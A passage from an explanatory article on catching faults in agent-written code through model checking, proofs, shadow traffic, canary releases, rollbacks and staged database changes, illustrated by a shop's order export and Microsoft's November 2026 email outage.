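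In the fifth row, the export has used up its attempts and the warehouse has no order. That satisfies "at most one order", so the shop needs another property to catch this failure, for example that every paid order is either at the warehouse or on a list of orders still to send.

The number of possible states grows very quickly as workers are added. Twenty independent workers with nine states each have 9²⁰ combinations, or about 12 billion billion, so developers usually check a model with two or three workers. Yuan and Zhang's findings suggest that this catches a large share of real failures, but it can miss those that need more workers. One of the 198 failures appeared only when more than 1,024 programs connected to Redis.

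### Proofs and who writes them

A *proof* can cover any number of workers and attempts. It usually shows that an invariant is *inductive*, meaning that it holds at the start and no permitted step can break it. Here the invariant is that the warehouse holds at most one order per key. This is true at the start because the warehouse holds no orders, and it stays true because a request with a new key adds one order and a request with a known key adds none. Since every attempt for an order uses the same key, the warehouse never holds that order twice.

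The argument depends on the warehouse looking up a key and storing it in one indivisible step. If the real warehouse does this in two steps, simultaneous requests can still create duplicates, even though the proof is correct for the model.

Proofs used to take specialists months, but AI agents may greatly reduce that work. At Datadog, agents turned design documents into specifications in TLA+, a language for describing a system's states and steps. Keles and colleagues also used Kani, which proves properties of Rust code for all inputs up to a chosen size. In redis-rust, Kani checked the rules for merging copies of data that different machines had changed. In the Helix project, each Kani check took about a minute, so an agent could run it after every edit.

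Anthropic's *How Datadog built a “universal machine tool” for Claude Code*, also from a company with a product to sell, describes a stricter arrangement. Datadog's system accepts a specification only after automated reasoning has proved that each invariant is inductive and a search has visited every reachable state. The specification must then pass simulations with injected faults and about a thousand random sequences of actions.

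A program checks the steps of an agent's proof, so a developer doesn't have to trust them, but the developer still has to compare the proved statement with what the system should do. If the shop's agent wrote the code, the model and the invariant, all three could contain the assumption that no reply means no order. The model would then have no state in which the warehouse records an order without answering, and the checker would approve the original patch.

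For this reason, people at Datadog defined the invariants, and the agents were "not allowed to invent system meaning". Keles and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete set of invariants can still create confidence in wrong behaviour. They compare the invariants with measurements from the running system and revise the checks when the two disagree.

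## What can a gradual release catch, and what can it not undo?

An invariant that nobody wrote down may still fail visibly once the new version handles real orders. Many teams therefore release a change in steps. They send the new version copies of real requests, then a small share of the real requests, then more, and go back to the old version if the measurements get worse.

### Copies of real requests

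*Shadow traffic* is a copy of the requests that users send to the live system. The old version still answers the users, while the new version handles the copy. Istio, a tool that directs traffic between services, discards the new version's responses, so that version's errors and delays don't reach users.

A team can watch whether the new version crashes or slows down, or it can compare the new version's responses with the old version's. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* recommends tools such as Diffy for the comparison, which is differential testing with inputs from real users. Some differences are harmless, such as the time printed in a response. If the team runs two copies of the old version, it can ignore anything that also differs between those copies.

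Discarding a response doesn't prevent external writes. If the shop ran the new export on a copy of the night's orders, the warehouse would receive every order from both versions, even if nobody retried anything. Velobot Wiki's *Shadow Traffic and Dark Launches* warns that copied requests can also charge cards, send e-mails and use up a partner's quota. It describes two ways to prevent this:

- The new version stops just before the write. The team can check its decisions, but the write itself remains untested.
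- The new version writes to a separate store, such as a fake warehouse. The team can then compare the orders in it with the real ones, but somebody has to decide how the fake replies.

If the fake always replies promptly, the new export never retries, and its orders match the old version's exactly. The account fault would also go undetected. The old version has no web endpoint for sending orders, so live traffic contains no such requests to copy.

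### A small share of real requests

In a *canary release*, a few copies of the program run the new version, handling real requests and making real writes. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation. The rest of the service keeps the old version and acts as the control. The shop could install the agent's patch on one of its 20 workers, which would then export about 5% of the orders.

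Google gives an example in which a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so it raises the overall error rate by one percentage point. This protects users but makes the fault hard to see in the overall figures, so the team has to measure each version separately.

The comparison with a control matters because conditions change. If the warehouse goes down during the release, both versions fail, even though the new one didn't cause the problem. *Canary analysis* (2018), an article on Google's automatic evaluation service, explains that the service tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control and doesn't try to establish that either is healthy. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* also recommends starting fresh copies of the old version at the same time as the canary, with the same amount of traffic. A program that has just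 started often behaves differently from one that has run for a week, for instance because it hasn't yet stored frequently used data in memory.

If the canary does much worse than the previous version, a tool can restore that version (a *rollback*) without waiting for a person. Otherwise, the new version's share grows. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives later stages of 10%, 50% and 100%. The first stage usually lasts from a few hours to a day and can expose a fivefold increase in crashes, but its sample is too small to reveal subtle changes.

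A *feature flag* is a setting that controls whether a running program uses a new piece of code. Developers can install the code everywhere with the flag off, then turn the flag on for 1% of customers and compare them with the rest. They can turn it off within seconds, without installing anything. But a flag controls only the code behind it. If the agent had put the retries behind a flag but not the new endpoint, turning the flag off would stop the duplicate orders and leave the account fault in place.

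Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimated that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. By that estimate, the other three quarters would still happen. The figure is the company's own and predates coding agents.

### How many requests does a canary need?

The formula for a company's chance of at least one outage also works for a canary. If *n* requests each trigger a fault with probability *p*, the fault occurs at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault in one request per 10,000, this gives:

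| Requests to the canary | Chance that the fault occurs at least once |
|---|---|
| 500 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

If the shop exports 10,000 orders a night and its canary worker handles 500 of them, the team would need 60 nights to collect the 30,000 orders required for 95%. A large website can receive 30,000 requests in seconds.

The formula assumes that requests are independent, which often isn't true. Suppose the fault affects only customers with an unusual address, and the shop assigns each customer to one version for the whole trial. If all those customers are in the control group, the canary can run for a year without a failure.

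The fault must also cause a failure that the monitoring detects. Suppose the old version fails on one request in 1,000 for ordinary reasons. In 30,000 requests, the old version would fail about 30 times and the new one about 33 times. Chance often produces a difference of that size, so the team would probably not notice the fault.

### When the faulty version looks better

A short trial would be long enough for the duplicate orders to appear. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, with 2% of the warehouse's replies lost, the canary worker's 500 orders would lead to about ten duplicates on the first night.

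The new version would probably still look better in the monitoring. Each old worker reports about ten of its 500 orders as failed, while the new one reports almost none, because its second attempt usually gets an answer. An automatic evaluation of error rates would therefore recommend giving the patch to all 20 workers. Google suggests using at most about a dozen measurements and considers response codes and response times the best for its example service, but neither would show the duplicate orders. To find them, the shop would have to compare the number of orders in the warehouse's books with the number it meant to send.

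The canary would also miss the patch's synchronised retries, because the other 19 workers still run the version without retries. Google warns that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet time of day is unlikely to expose them.

Other faults depend on the date. An error in how the code handles 29 February won't appear in a canary in March, and one in the annual accounts may not appear for ten months. Memory leaks can take weeks to exhaust a machine, so a one-day canary may miss them.

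### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

A change can pass a gradual release and then months of ordinary use before it fails. On 12 November 2026, many of Microsoft's customers lost access to their e-mail for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a dormant defect in Windows that affected the gateway servers connecting users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service. The defect was in a special configuration of those servers and didn't affect standard Windows installations.

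The outage came from a fix that Microsoft began to install in July. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible, said the update went through "safe deployment" and reached the whole world over several weeks with no observed problems. The update then ran for more than three months without harm.

Under certain loads, the defect made parts of an internal Windows process wait for each other until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The effect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had run load tests, but mostly with different traffic and on weaker machines with fewer cores.

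Three conditions then coincided:

1. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online.
2. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service. The final report attributes this to planned maintenance, while the preliminary account blamed an unrelated issue.
3. North American traffic reached its daily peak.

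Microsoft considers this combination normal, and the servers should have handled it. Instead, a failure spread from server to server and left more than 80% of them unresponsive in less than two hours.

The fault didn't appear between July and November because the chance of failure depended on load. It was practically zero at ordinary load and became high once the load on the newer machines passed a certain level. The gateways must have handled an enormous number of requests in those months, enough by the detection formula to reveal almost any fault if every request had been equally likely to fail. More weeks at ordinary load wouldn't have helped, but a load test on the newer machines with realistic traffic might have.

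The age of the change also made it hard to reverse. Lamanna said that rollback, feature flags and "flighting", Microsoft's word for releasing to one group after another, couldn't quickly revert it (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Lamanna gave no reason beyond the change's age. One likely difficulty is that restoring the July version would also have removed everything Microsoft had changed since.

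Engineers instead wrote a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. Each server then had to be taken out of service, restarted, updated, restarted again and returned to service, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The first servers had the correction 15 hours after the outage began. Meanwhile, some servers had come back and failed again because all the waiting traffic arrived at once.

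Microsoft described the outage as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage* (2026). El Cronista reports that Microsoft's final report also rules out AI tools. Both statements come from Microsoft, but no evidence contradicts them.

Most of Microsoft's planned repairs would limit the spread of a failure instead of detecting more faults before release. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), the company intends to divide the gateways' capacity into separate parts and to change where Teams traffic goes after a failure. Amazon's main published safeguard after its December interruption was mandatory peer review for production access, which acts earlier. Unlike peer review, partitioning can limit the damage from faults that no reviewer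 or canary has found.

### More changes and shorter canaries

A team that releases more often has less time to observe each release. Google strongly advises against running several canaries at once, because one can distort another's measurements and engineers struggle to keep track of them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. If such a company's releases grew at the same rate and it ran one canary at a time, each canary would run for about a third as long. A canary that used to receive 30,000 requests would receive about 9,700, and its chance of triggering the one-in-10,000 fault would fall from 95% to 62%.

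The company could instead combine three times as many changes in each release and run each canary for as long as before. But then it couldn't tell from a bad result which change was responsible, and a rollback would remove the good changes too. Google recommends small releases partly for this reason.

Faster repairs create the same pressure. Microsoft wants urgent security fixes to reach all its servers safely within an hour of detection, according to internal memos seen by Reuters and reported in Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*. An earlier fix had taken five to six days. An hour is long enough to notice a sharp rise in errors, but too short to reveal faults that appear only at other times of day.

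Direct evidence on how well release practices handle agents' changes is scarce. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) cites two broader findings. Google's 2025 DORA research linked AI adoption to higher output and less stable deliveries. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, examined about 22,000 developers and found that production incidents per pull request rose 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily.

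An increase of that size would more than triple the rate. A larger number of pull requests can't explain it alone, because the figure is per request. But pull requests have also grown longer, and heavy users of AI may differ from other teams in other ways. Neither finding, as Woodruff reports it, separates teams that use canaries from teams that don't. He also concedes that nobody has traced a particular outage to AI-written code, and presents his argument as a warning about a growing risk.

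### What remains after a rollback

A rollback replaces the program, but everything the program has already done stays in place. For the faults in the order export and its later patches, the shop would face the following:

| What the new version did | State after the rollback | What the shop can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Created a second order | The warehouse still has both | Cancel one before it ships, or ask for the parcel back |
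| Entered an order under a stranger's account | The order is still there | Correct the records and tell both customers |
| Uploaded customers' addresses | The storage company still has them | Delete the files and find out who opened them |
| Deleted a failed order from the list | The order is still missing | Compare paid orders with the warehouse's books and resend it |

Developers call such repairs *compensating actions*. Each is a new external write that can fail or arrive too late, and none can undo the disclosure of an address. A canary reduces the number of repairs needed. On the first night, one worker running the new code would create about a twentieth of the duplicates that all 20 would.

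The shop can prepare for these repairs by storing the program's version number with every order, so it can find the affected orders later. It can also delay steps that are hard to reverse. For example, the export could mark a failed order as deleted and erase it only after 30 days.

Microsoft's outage shows how queuing can protect e-mail. E-mail systems queue messages and try again if the recipient's server doesn't respond. Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours and found that no business messages were permanently lost. But it couldn't undo the day of disruption for customers. Some British police forces had problems with e-mail and online crime reports, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

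A rollback can also cause new harm. The new version of `send_order` puts orders in a queue, and another part of the new version sends them on. If the shop returns to the old version while 300 orders are in the queue, nothing sends them on, and those customers don't receive their parcels.

### Changing a database in stages

During a canary release, the old and new versions use the same database, and after a rollback the old version has to work with the data the new one stored. A change to the database's structure therefore has to work with both versions.

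Suppose the shop wants to settle the dispute over `sent`, which one team took to mean that the warehouse had the order. An agent could replace the yes/no column `sent` with `confirmed_at`, which records when the warehouse confirmed the order. If it did so in one step, its tests would pass, because they use one version of the program and a newly created database. In production, the 19 old workers would fail as soon as they tried to use `sent`, and rolling back the canary wouldn't restore the column.

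A safer sequence keeps both columns for a while:

1. Add the empty column `confirmed_at`. Existing programs continue to use `sent`.
2. Install a version that fills both columns but still reads `sent`.
3. Once every worker runs that version, fill in `confirmed_at` for older orders from the warehouse's records.
4. Install a version that reads `confirmed_at` and still fills both columns.
5. When all other programs have stopped reading `sent`, install a version that no longer fills it.
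6. Delete `sent`.

At step 4, the team can still return to the version from step 2, because both columns are up to date. After step 5, new orders have no value in `sent`, so the version from step 2 would treat them as unsent and send them again. After step 6, the version from step 4 would fail too, because it writes to a column that no longer exists.

An agent can write all six steps in a few minutes, but the team has to spread them over several releases and leave time between them to find problems. The team also has to ask the refund team whether the refund program still reads `sent`, since that program may be in another repository. Step 6 destroys data that only a backup can restore, so the agent's database account shouldn't have permission to run it.
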